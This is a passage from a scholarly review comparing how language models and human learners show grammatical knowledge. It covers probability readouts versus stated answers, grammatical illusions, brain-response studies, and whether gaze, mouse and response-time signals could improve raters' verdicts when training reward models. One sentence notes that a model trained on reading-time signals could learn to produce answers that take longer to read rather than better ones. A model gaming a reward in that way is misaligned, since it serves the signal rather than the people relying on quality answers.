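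A defender of Katzir could reply that the written steps change the text the model is responding to. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that avoids this objection because it can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It was given a sentence about someone who was making lamps out of glow sticks and jars and needed bigger jars because something didn't fit, and it had to fill in which things were too large. After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Neither the text nor the parameters had changed, so the extra computation must have changed the ranking.

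Katzir is still right about part of the evidence. The glow-stick sentence tests common sense, and most of the grammar experiments used models that do a fixed amount of computation for each word. If such a model assigns a higher probability to "The keys is" than to "The keys are", it will do so every time, so a lapse of attention can't explain the error. A correct answer after written reasoning also doesn't show that the model's probabilities already reflected the rule. The model may have applied the rule the way a student applies one she has memorized, as Ellis's learners could when they had unlimited time.

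Millière takes a position between these two. He accepts that poor test conditions can make a model look worse than it is, but he doesn't think this is the same as linguists' distinction between competence and performance. He thinks a closer parallel would be a model that can represent a grammatical feature but sometimes doesn't behave accordingly because several mechanisms compete, like the memorized sums and the general method. Researchers have to look inside the network to find such a case, since a difference between two test scores could have many other causes.

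### Matched tests

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply to machines the same caution that psychologists apply to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they do so partly because they can't yet control their hands well. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface.

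A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

Firestone recommends giving machines humanlike limits, giving people machinelike limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. He was writing mainly about recognizing images, but a dispute about grammar shows that his advice matters for language too. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on agreement in sentences with one clause nested inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The people had received instructions, training and feedback,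 while the models were given only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

The examples may have shown the models what the task was or taught them something about nested sentences. The training the people received may also have done either, so Lampinen's comparison is still fairer than the original. His comparison also weakens conclusions from prompts without examples, including many of those in the experiments on the gap.

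Researchers should also score people and models by the same standard. A reader who knows English can still accept "the key to the cabinets are missing." Millière warns against excusing people's grammatical mistakes as slips while counting every mistake by a model as evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

### Are models held to a lower standard?

Evelina Leivada and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that researchers ask people for judgments but credit models with knowledge based on their probabilities. People can judge one sentence at a time, while a test based on probabilities usually has to compare two. In their view, if probabilities revealed knowledge of grammar, a cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) continues this criticism, and treats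 people's success when asked for judgments as the standard for whether a model's linguistic competence is humanlike.

Hu and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect a cutoff to work. In their account, a sentence is probable if people often want to express its message and if it expresses that message without errors. Suppose that writers make an error with probability ε, and that each error is one of K equally likely ones. Then, approximately:

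P(good sentence) = P(message) × (1 − ε)

P(same sentence with one error) = P(message) × ε/K

When we divide the probability of the good sentence by that of the faulty one, the message cancels out. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the good sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether they are about shopping or photosynthesis. But if the faulty sentence has a different message that is 10,000 times as common, it is about ten times as probable as the good one. "Cordelia went to the store herself" may therefore be less probable than "He went to the store herself", because people write about "he" far more often than about Cordelia.

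A cutoff on raw probability also can't work because a model gives every sentence, even a faulty one, some probability above zero, and a good sentence can always be made longer and less probable. Any faulty sentence will therefore rank above some good ones. Hu and colleagues tried adjusting the probabilities for length and word frequency, but none of the adjustments separated good and bad sentences well. Within pairs of sentences, however, a larger difference in probability tended to go with a larger difference in people's ratings.

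This is a good defense of comparing pairs, which is also normal practice in research on people. ERP researchers compare average responses to matched correct and faulty sentences, and they don't expect a single voltage to separate all correct sentences from all faulty ones. If such a cutoff were required, most of the brain evidence would fail too.

Leivada and colleagues are right, more narrowly, that someone who claims a model judges grammar as people do should compare its judgments with people's. A readout can show that a model distinguishes two sentences, but not that it would judge either one as a person would. The improvement in larger models' answers is therefore better evidence for such a claim than any improvement in their probabilities.

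### Testing the predictions

If the analogy is useful, it should give us testable predictions about models. The human evidence suggests three: feedback on judgments should narrow the gap, implicit and explicit knowledge should each sometimes appear without the other, and less capable systems should show a larger gap.

In Tokowicz and MacWhinney's pilot study, learners judged sentences better when they got feedback. Tuning gives models practice at answering questions, and it usually made their answers about grammar more accurate, but it also changed the probabilities. In White and Arase's experiment, tuning widened Gemma 4's gap between answers and readouts from 4 points to 29, with the answers ahead both times.

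Tuning doesn't give a model feedback on grammar, so this is a loose test. Song and colleagues describe a closer one by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did, which suggests that practice can improve a model's reports about itself. Song and colleagues are cautious because the experiment didn't account for how similar the models were. A better test for grammar would train a model to judge some constructions, then check whether its answers about other constructions moved closer to the probabilities it assigned before the training.

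The second prediction holds. The Spanish students' results for gender and number went in opposite directions, and so do the results for many small and large models.

This agreement only weakly supports the analogy, because almost any two imperfect tests will disagree in both directions if researchers try enough people, models and sentences. The causes also look different. Jiang thinks his readers had never learned to apply the plural rule automatically, whereas Gemma 4's readouts were much better in the base version, before tuning made them worse.

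Evidence from models mostly supports the third prediction. Hu and Frank, Song and colleagues, and Chen and Jumelet all found that readouts outperformed answers by a wider margin in smaller models. But the gap did not clearly shrink with size in every model family that Hu and Frank tested, and it was small in languages with very little text online. A gap can appear only if the model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones in some way that its answers don't reflect.

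The human evidence for this prediction is weaker. The French students fit it, since their judgments started at chance and improved over the course. Batterink and Neville's unsuccessful learners don't, because they showed no significant P600 that their judgments could have failed to reflect. They may have known too little for a gap to appear, like models in languages with little text. Hu and Frank also warn against treating a small model as a child and a large one as an adult. They used size and training time only as rough measures of how well a model can handle the demands of a test.

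All three predictions would also follow from the simpler idea that tests differ in what they require, so they can't show that people and models share a cause. A more revealing test would give learners and models the same sentences and take both kinds of measure from each. If the cause were the same, the two measures should disagree on the same constructions in learners and models, and the same change to the task should reduce the disagreement in both. Ma and Xu came closest to this by giving models experiments designed for people, but they didn't record the models' probabilities.

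## Do native speakers register faults in a text that they do not report?

Native speakers sometimes register grammatical errors that they don't report, but there is little evidence that they do the same with errors of meaning. In one experiment, readers distracted by a tone accepted about half of the sentences with badly scrambled word order, yet their brains still responded to the errors they had missed. When people overlook a word that makes a question nonsensical, researchers have found at most weak signs in their eye movements or brain responses that they registered it.

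Most raters are fluent in the language they rate, so we can't infer much about them from learners. A second-year student of Spanish accepts *el casa* because she hasn't mastered gender. A native speaker of English who accepts "the key to the cabinets are missing" knows the agreement rule, and would probably correct the sentence if someone pointed to the verb.

### How reliable are native speakers' judgments?

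In most syntax articles, the judgments are the author's own, sometimes with feedback from colleagues. Critics have long suspected that many are wrong, so several researchers have compared them with those of ordinary speakers. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, did this for the English examples in a popular textbook, and at least 98% of the judgments held up. Some of these examples were very easy, such as the choice between "The bear snuffled" and "The bear snuffleds".

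Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested harder material in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drawing 150 pairs of sentence types at random from a decade of articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. In each pair, a linguist had marked one sentence as bad or doubtful, and the other was similar but better. The 936 participants, who had no special training, agreed with the linguists on about 95% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. Agreement ranged from 85% to 99%, depending on the task and the statistical test. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful one by Mahowald and colleagues, who found that the differences in acceptability ranged from very large to nonexistent.

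Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, suspected that these rates overstated the reliability of published judgments, because many native speakers see English examples before publication and a random sample includes many contrasts that nobody disputes. They looked for published judgments in their own languages, Hebrew and Japanese, that seemed wrong to them. They chose 14 doubtful contrasts in each language, added four obvious ones, and asked 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers to rate the sentences from 1 to 7.

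Speakers' ratings confirmed all eight obvious contrasts, but only seven of the doubtful ones in Hebrew and ten in Japanese. In two of the Hebrew pairs, speakers significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as bad. Another Hebrew pair differed in adjective order, as in "a brown Swiss cow" and "a Swiss brown cow". Speakers rated the supposedly bad order 6.1 out of 7 and the good one 6.4, but the difference wasn't significant. Because Linzen and Oseki deliberately picked doubtful cases, we can't use their results to estimate how often published judgments in these languages are wrong.

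These rates are averages over many people, while a rater usually works alone or with a few others. For the doubtful contrasts, the most common response was often to give both sentences the same score. When Linzen and Oseki repeated their analysis with only 20 of the participants, four Hebrew contrasts and seven Japanese ones held up. They estimate that researchers may need about 100 people to detect differences this small clearly.

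Individual speakers judge sentences fairly consistently in some tests and less so in others. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* reports generally high reliability when the same people judged sentences again. Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a simple increase in the number of items*, found only moderate reliability for individual participants in experiments on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be linked to, such as "the claim that Mary bought" in "What did you hear the claim that Mary bought?" Measurements became more precise when each participant judged six sentences of each type. One native speaker's judgment is therefore good evidence about an obvious error but weak evidence about a subtle one.

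Speakers can also be reliable and wrong. If everyone overlooks the same error, their judgments will agree perfectly.

### Speakers who reject what they say

In the 1970s, the linguist William Labov described speakers whose judgments contradicted their own speech. Some people in Philadelphia used "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Gas is expensive anymore". When he asked them about it, they said they didn't use it, and one man didn't recognize it as English.

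People may deny using a form because they think it sounds uneducated, but embarrassment alone doesn't explain why a speaker would be baffled by his own construction. He has implicit knowledge of how to use "anymore" in this way but gives the wrong answer when asked. He reports a fault where his own usage suggests there is none, which is the opposite of missing one. A rater could similarly mark down wording that she uses herself.

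Speech also contains slips, so we shouldn't always trust what people say over what they judge. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) cites experiments in which people completed phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". On average, they wrongly used a plural verb in 13% of these completions, and wrongly used a singular verb in 3% of completions of phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Most English speakers would reject "The key to the cabinets are on the table" if they thought about it. The people in these experiments broke a rule that they normally follow, unlike Labov's speakers, who used "anymore" as a regular part of their dialect.

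### Agreement errors that sound right

Readers overlook the same agreement error that speakers make. In "The key to the cabinet were rusty", the wrong verb is easy to notice. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" sounds better, although the subject is still "key". Linguists call this agreement attraction, because the verb seems to agree with the nearby plural noun. It produces one of several kinds of grammatical illusion, which are sentences that native speakers tend to accept at first even though they break a rule or make no sense.

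Parker's introduction to *Linguistic Illusions* (2025) gives other examples, including "The bodybuilder who worked with the trainers injured themselves". People even tend to prefer "The artist who the dealer who the buyer called appreciated the publicity", which is missing a verb, to the complete version. Agreement attraction occurs in nearly every language that researchers have tested, but it doesn't fool every reader every time, and it mostly disappears when people have time to think. *Language Processing at Its Trickiest* (2020) also contrasts people's generally reliable judgments with the few kinds of sentence that mislead them.

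Phillips, Wagers and Lau (2011) observe in *Grammatical Illusions and Selective Fallibility in Real-Time Language Comprehension* that readers apply some complex rules very accurately but make many mistakes with simpler ones. These errors therefore don't simply reflect the difficulty of the rule.

In a self-paced reading study, Wagers and colleagues found that participants slowed down less at a wrong verb after a plural noun than after a singular noun such as "cabinet". This suggests that readers don't fully register the agreement errors that they accept, since they would otherwise slow down just as much.

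Wagers and colleagues also used sentences like "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning honk back cheerfully", where the plural noun doesn't come between the subject and its verb. In one experiment, using "drivers" instead of "driver" removed the slowdown completely. In another, it reduced the slowdown by about 50 ms two words after the verb. Reading times show the same illusion as judgments.

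Even the remaining slowdown doesn't prove that readers registered errors in sentences they would have accepted. It could come entirely from the sentences in which they noticed the error, as could the average P600 of a group of learners.

Wagers and colleagues explain the illusion through memory. When readers reach a plural verb, they search their memory for a plural subject and sometimes retrieve "cabinets" instead of "key". On this account, they have stored the sentence correctly but check the verb against the wrong noun. If the check succeeds, they register no mismatch and do not slow down.

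Readers may also take several words to decide that a sentence is wrong. Blackwell, Bates and Fisher (1996), in *The Time Course of Grammaticality Judgment*, asked people to judge sentences after each word. "Her older friend eating some cake" looks as if it lacks "was", but it could continue "was watching TV". For errors like this, people changed their judgments at different points over several words. An experimenter who looks for a delay at one word could therefore miss some readers' reactions.

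### More people have been to Russia than I have

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many English speakers until they try to say what it means. "More people" sets up a comparison between two groups, but "I" is only one person. *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) describes such sentences as seeming acceptable and meaningful to speakers at first, but incoherent on reflection.

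O'Connor, Pancheva and Kaiser, in *Evidence for online repair of Escher sentences*, compared reading times and ratings for these sentences, which are named after M. C. Escher's picture of an impossible staircase. Twenty-four students read sentences such as "More judges vacationed in Florida than the lawyer did because of the beautiful beaches", and similar ones with "than lawyers did", which make sense. They rated each sentence from 1 to 7 after reading it.

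The students read the second word after "did" about 77 ms more slowly in the incoherent sentences. Students who slowed down more did not rate the incoherent sentences significantly lower, and the sentences that caused longer delays were not rated significantly lower either. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that readers had difficulty whether or not they consciously noticed the problem. In a second experiment, with 40 people online, readers again slowed down soon after "did".

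This is better evidence of a hidden signal than the agreement experiments provide, but it has two weaknesses. The students did report some of the difficulty, rating the incoherent sentences about 4.5 on average and the coherent ones about 5.8. The study also found no relationship between delays and ratings, but it had only 24 people and 48 sentences. Differences between readers are often unreliable, as Haller and colleagues found, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. O'Connor and colleagues don't report whether readers slowed down at the sentences they rated 6 or 7.

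A delay also doesn't show what the reader noticed. O'Connor and colleagues think readers repair the sentence by taking it to mean that people have been to Russia more often than the speaker has. In their first experiment, readers found the illusion slightly more acceptable with "vacationed in Florida", which a person can do many times, than with "retired to Florida". A reader who makes this repair may slow down and then honestly say the sentence is fine, because her repaired version is fine.

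### Where should the survivors be buried?

Nearly 90% of people in one study answered "yes" to the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", although a man who has a widow is dead. Bohan uses this example in a doctoral thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007), to introduce errors of meaning that people miss. In a better-known case, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", even though the Ark was Noah's.

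"After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" has the same kind of fault. The question is grammatical, and readers know that survivors are alive, but "survivors" fits so well with an air crash that they often don't check whether it also fits with "buried". In "The cat will bake the food", one word doesn't suit the topic, and readers easily notice it.

Readers may miss the errors because they do only as much work on the meaning as they think they need, which researchers call shallow processing. A reader who never combines "survivors" with "buried" has no contradiction to register. Alternatively, a reader may register the contradiction without becoming aware of it, in which case her eyes or brain should respond differently than when she reads a sensible question.

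To decide between these explanations, Bohan compared errors that participants reported, errors they missed, and matched sentences without an error. In several experiments, he also used a questionnaire to check that participants knew the relevant facts, since someone who thinks Moses built the Ark hasn't overlooked an error. His comparison tests more directly whether people register what they don't report, because many of the learner experiments did not separate brain responses by the person's answer.

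When participants reported an error, their eye movements were severely disrupted slightly after the critical word, and their ERPs showed a late positive wave. For missed errors, the thesis reports some signs of unconscious processing in both measures, but describes them as weak and in need of replication.

The published articles give less support to the idea that readers register errors they don't report. In 2008, Bohan and his supervisor, Anthony Sanford, published one of the eye-tracking experiments from the thesis. Neither early nor late measures of reading showed disruption unless the reader also reported the error. In *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011) looked for a brain response to missed errors and found no evidence of one.

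The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A weak effect that appears in only some analyses may be noise, or it may be real but too small for these experiments to detect reliably. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Bohan worked on all of them. The evidence favors shallow processing, but it doesn't rule out a small response to faults that readers don't report.

Sanford and colleagues (2011) found an N400 after easy errors but not after difficult ones, even when people noticed them. The lack of an N400 after a missed difficult error is therefore little help in judging whether people registered it.

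German provides a better test. In *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014) played similar sentences to German speakers. When listeners noticed a difficult error, their N400 and late positive wave were both larger than when they missed one. The difference in the N400 is what we would expect if listeners hadn't fully processed the errors they missed. A second pair of experiments confirmed the difference between German and English. Tune and colleagues suggest that speakers of the two languages give different weight to the words themselves and to what the context leads them to expect.

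A method developed in German for finding errors of this kind with the N400 might therefore not work in English. In both languages, brain responses were larger when people had noticed the error and could simply have reported it.

### Scrambled sentences and a distracting tone

The clearest evidence that native speakers register errors they don't report concerns word order. *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness* (Batterink and Neville, 2013) used sentences such as "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby", which contain errors native speakers would normally notice. To make participants miss some of these errors, the experimenters gave them a second task. During each sentence, participants heard a short tone and pressed a key as quickly as possible to say whether it was low, medium or high. After each sentence, they said whether it was grammatical.

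The words appeared one at a time, every 300 ms. In some sentences, the tone came 200 ms before the wrong word, so participants were still processing it when that word appeared. In others, the tone came well after the wrong word.

| Timing of the tone | Errors reported | Correct sentences rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well after the wrong word | 89% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Just before the wrong word | 51% | 6% | 1.6 |

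When participants reported an error, their ERPs showed an early negative wave, between 100 and 400 ms, followed by a late positive wave of the P600 type. Missed errors also produced the early negative wave, but a second negative wave followed it instead of a positive one. Participants also took longer to identify the tone when they missed an error (median 712 ms) than when they accepted a correct sentence (678 ms).

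Batterink and Neville conclude that the brain analyzes sentence structure automatically, and that awareness is necessary only later, when the reader tries to repair the sentence. *The Automatic but Flexible and Content-Dependent Nature of Syntax* reports a somewhat similar negative wave after some agreement errors involving a word masked so that readers couldn't consciously see it. This is weaker evidence about raters, because they can see every word.

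Some of the early wave could be a leftover response to the word before the critical one, which differed between the two kinds of sentence. Readers saw "Lisa's" before the misplaced "by", but "brandy" before the correctly placed one. Batterink and Neville reply that the differences before the critical word were small and brief. But the tone also sounded while different words were on the screen, which might have contributed to the 34 ms delay.

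Participants may also have noticed some of the errors counted as "missed". They gave a yes-or-no answer at the end of each sentence, so they could have noticed something odd and forgotten it, or felt too unsure to call the sentence wrong. They seem to have been cautious, since they rejected only 6% of the correct sentences.

Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that each sentence gives the reader an impression of wrongness, and she reports an error only when the impression is strong enough. With the rates in the table for the early tone, the errors she misses will still seem worse than the correct sentences she accepts by about 0.9 standard deviations on average, and the errors she reports will seem worse by about 2.5. We should therefore expect a response to missed errors even if people have only one source of knowledge about the sentence.

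The early wave doesn't fit this simple account, under which it should have been much smaller for missed errors than for reported ones. It was 1.7 microvolts for missed errors and 0.9 for errors that participants reported with the same early tone, although the difference wasn't quite significant. The late positive wave fits the account better, since it appeared only with reported errors. The brain may therefore have registered the wrong word at an early stage, whether or not the reader reported it.

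If learners, like native speakers, show no P600 when they accept a faulty sentence, the P600 that Tokowicz and MacWhinney found for gender errors may have come mainly from the sentences that their students rejected. The P600 also depends on the task. Schacht, Sommer and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Task Effects on N400 and P600*, repeated an earlier experiment but asked about individual words instead of whether the sentence was correct. The P600 at the back of the scalp disappeared, and a late negative wave appeared at the front. The N400 remained but was smaller. The P600 may therefore be a poor way to find errors that a reader isn't looking for.

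### Which faults leave a hidden signal?

Whether there is anything to recover from a fluent reader depends on the kind of fault and on why she missed it.

| Fault | What readers report | What other measures show | Evidence of a hidden signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled word order, with a distraction | About half of the errors | An early brain response and a short delay even for missed errors | Good for the average, weak for any one sentence |
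| Incoherent comparison | A lower rating, but often not a very low one | Slower reading, with no clear relationship to the rating | Suggestive |
| Wrong verb near a plural noun | Often accepted in a quick judgment | Slowing shrinks or disappears | Little |
| Wrong word that suits the topic | Often missed | Clear disruption mainly when readers report the error | Weak and inconsistent |

Even for scrambled word order, the signal in a single response is faint. Given the estimates of reaction-time variation that Meyen and colleagues list, a delay of 34 ms has a d′ of 0.1 to 0.4. Someone who used one such reaction time to guess whether an accepted sentence contained an error would be right about 52% to 58% of the time. That is still better than using the verdict alone, which is "grammatical" whether or not the accepted sentence contains an error. But Batterink and Neville's readers had to identify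 a tone while they read. When the tone came well after the error, they reported 89% of the errors, which left few unreported errors for reaction times to reveal.

If a reader misses a wrong word because she never combines its meaning with the rest of the sentence, more precise recordings can't reveal that she noticed the contradiction, because she didn't. Changing what she does while reading may help more. Bohan found that the number of errors people detected depended on their instructions and on how much else they had to keep in mind. Agreement attraction also weakens when people have time to consider their judgment.

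## Can reading behaviour and response times improve on raters' stated verdicts?

There is little evidence so far that reading behaviour and response times can improve on raters' stated verdicts. Reading behaviour can help predict which of two answers a person will choose, and response times can indicate how strongly she prefers it. But researchers have mostly scored these signals by how well they reproduce stated choices, which can't show that the signals are more accurate than the choices. In an experiment on detecting lies, where researchers did compare an indirect signal with the truth, the signal did no better than guessing.

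### How choices train a reward model

A company uses raters' choices between two answers to train a reward model, a second network that can score any answer. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, describe the usual formula, in which the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

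P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 88% of the time. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if she chose A and 2.13 if she chose B.

The rater's choice is therefore the standard of correctness. If raters prefer an answer because they have overlooked a false statement in it, the reward model learns to favor answers like it. An indirect signal could correct this only if it sometimes indicated a different answer from the one the rater chose, and was usually right when it did.

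### A warning from lie detection

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney reported a signal of this kind in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, participants watched interviews with "suspects", half of whom had taken a $100 bill from a bookshelf. All the suspects denied taking it, so half were lying. When participants said who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time.

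They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into the categories "truth" and "lie". Before each word, a suspect's photo appeared too briefly to notice. They sorted the words slightly faster when the photo matched the word, for example when a liar's face came before "deceitful". Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that indirect measures detect lies more accurately than people's stated verdicts. Newspapers and broadcasters reported the finding widely, and some advised people to trust their instincts.

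This study produced the 4.4 ms difference that Franz and von Luxburg found to be tiny compared with the variation in individual reaction times. When they used each reaction time to guess whether the photo and the word matched, one method was right 50.6% of the time and another 49.3%. Even with the best cutoff for each participant, chosen after seeing the correct answers, which exaggerates accuracy, they reached only 53.7%. Averaging did not produce a useful lie detector either, because the distributions still overlapped heavily however they combined the trials.

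The journal invited ten Brinke and colleagues to respond, but they declined and said they hoped experts in methods and mathematics would take up the question. A court that had relied on jurors' reaction times instead of their verdicts would still have been relying on guesses.

### Gaze and mouse movements

Eye movements might seem more promising, because a rater has to read an answer before judging it. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gave a reward model information about gaze, such as how long readers look at each word. In the best results with one version of Llama 3, this raised accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.9% to 70.2% on one test set and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. The sets contained 416 and 364 comparisons, so the gains amount to about 18 and 28 more correct predictions.

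However, nobody recorded the raters' eye movements. Another network, trained on recordings of other people reading other texts, predicted gaze from the words of each answer, so the predictions would be the same whether the rater had noticed a mistake or skipped the paragraph. They may have helped the reward model because they summarize something useful about how people read, but they can't reveal a reaction that an individual rater didn't report.

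The same group later recorded real gaze in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), tracking the eyes of 24 people who rated pairs of answers and then chose the better one. People read preferred and rejected answers differently, but the answers also differed in their words, so a longer look could reflect harder vocabulary as well as the reader's opinion. As with lies, a difference between averages doesn't show how often gaze would identify the preferred answer in a single pair.

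Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on individual pairs in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Fifty-nine online workers talked to language models about topics of their choice while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through their webcams, roughly where they were looking. In 695 of the tasks, workers compared two answers side by side. Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

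Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, partly because people had to scroll through long answers. Gaze was more useful for short ones. The 64% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used all the data to select the 50 most useful features before testing the predictions on parts of the same data.

This experiment treated the stated choice as the correct answer, so a signal that agrees with it 64% of the time can't improve on it, but can partly replace it when it is missing. This is useful because Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. When they trained eight language models on preferences predicted from behavior, the models' answers improved nearly three times as much as with preferences predicted from text alone. This comparison did not include training on the preferences users had stated.

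People may linger on answers they like, but they also slow down at confusing passages. A model trained on such signals could therefore learn to write answers that take longer to read instead of better ones.

### What a response time adds to a choice

Response times have a clearer theoretical link to preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of how people decide between two options, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers. The barriers are at +a, where she chooses answer A, and −a, where she chooses B. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, which represents how much more she values A than B. A more cautious person has barriers farther apart. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these formulas:

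P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

For positive values, tanh rises from 0 towards 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The formula for the choice has the same form as the one for reward models, so the drift-diffusion model adds response times to an assumption that companies already make. With a = 1, it gives the following values, with time in arbitrary units:

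| Strength of preference (v) | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

When v rises from 2 to 3, the probability of choosing A barely changes, but the mean time falls by almost a third. A rater with either value of v would nearly always choose A, so we could learn little from her choices about which value she had, and more from her response times. Choices are informative when preferences are weak, since between v = 0 and v = 0.5 the probability rises by 23 percentage points while the time falls by only 8%.

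A response time can show how strong a rater's preference is, but not that she really prefers the answer she rejected. Suppose a rater chooses A, and we know that she has a preference of strength 0.5 but not which answer it favors. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, there is a 73% chance that she really prefers A, however long she took, because in this model the choice and the time are independent for a given strength. When the strength is unknown, a long response suggests a weaker preference, and so a greater chance that noise decided the choice. That may justify giving the choice less weight, but not reversing it.

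The model also doesn't show whether the rater's preference is well founded. If she hasn't noticed that an answer contains an invented quotation, she may value that answer highly and choose it quickly. Her fast response would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

### From simulated times to real raters

Much of the evidence that response times help comes from simulations. Sawarni and colleagues used a real collection of computer-generated images, but simulated the preferences and response times with a scoring model and drift-diffusion formulas. Their method recovered the preferences more accurately than one that used choices alone.

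Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, started with real food choices made by groups of 42, 31 and 39 people. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used the fitted models to simulate new choices and response times. A learning system identified each simulated person's favorite option with fewer errors when it used response times as well as choices. In a separate test on artificial data, the benefit came mainly from strong preferences, as the formulas predict. However, simulated people follow the model exactly, whereas a real rater's response time may include distractions, such as checking a phone.

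Response times may be especially useful when a company pools choices from many people. Suppose two thirds of raters slightly prefer A (v = 1) and one third strongly prefer B (v = −3). About 59% of the choices will favor A, but the average preference favors B, at (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33. A company with only one anonymous choice from each person can't detect this from the choices alone. It could if it also had response times, since people who strongly prefer B would decide in less than half as much time, on average, as those who slightly prefer A.

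Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this problem in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They tested it on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment that day and a larger one later. They estimated how much people cared about the amount and the delay, then measured how closely the estimates matched the group's average preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. Estimates from choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, and adding response times raised the score to 0.998.

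The average preferences that served as the target came from analyzing each participant's choices separately, so the response times helped to recover what a fuller record of stated choices would have shown. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If some raters are slower only because they take more care, it will wrongly classify them as indifferent. Favoring B in the example means deciding that a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones, which is a judgment about fairness rather than a correction of anyone's verdict.

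The most relevant test used response times from people who had rated language models' answers. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) analyzed a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers had compared pairs of answers, and each pair had received four verdicts. They ranked the comparisons by the probable strength of the preference and trained reward models on the rankings. To allow for slow raters and long texts, they compared response times only when they came from the same rater and involved answers of similar length.

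Response times did not help. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3 points. Even rankings based on random numbers beat ordinary training on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, although not on the separate benchmark. A gain over ordinary training therefore doesn't prove that a signal contains information, so researchers should also compare the signal with a scrambled version of itself.

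Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' other tasks may have obscured the signal. The raters also had to judge several qualities of each answer and justify their preferences, which took extra time. Reading time is another problem. In Li and colleagues' food experiments, people needed an estimated average of between 0.4 and 0.75 seconds to take in the options. A rater may need a minute or more to read two long answers, and that time varies with their length and difficulty, so a one-second difference in how long she deliberates is hard to detect.

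### Brain responses as feedback

A few researchers have used EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp, as feedback for machines. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that estimates a person's satisfaction with a generated image and uses the estimate to guide further images. It is meant for people who have difficulty speaking or typing, for example because of the disease ALS, and for them even a rough estimate could be valuable. The system doesn't show that EEG can correct the verdict of someone who is able to give one.

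In robotics, researchers have used a kind of ERP that appears when a person sees a machine make a mistake. The response is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to stop and press a button. But *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user or continual adjustment. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) warns that frequent errors in reading the signal can disrupt the machine's training. Unlike a robot's wrong turn, which is visible at a particular moment, a mistake in an essay may have no single word at which a brain response should begin.

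### A weak signal or another rater?

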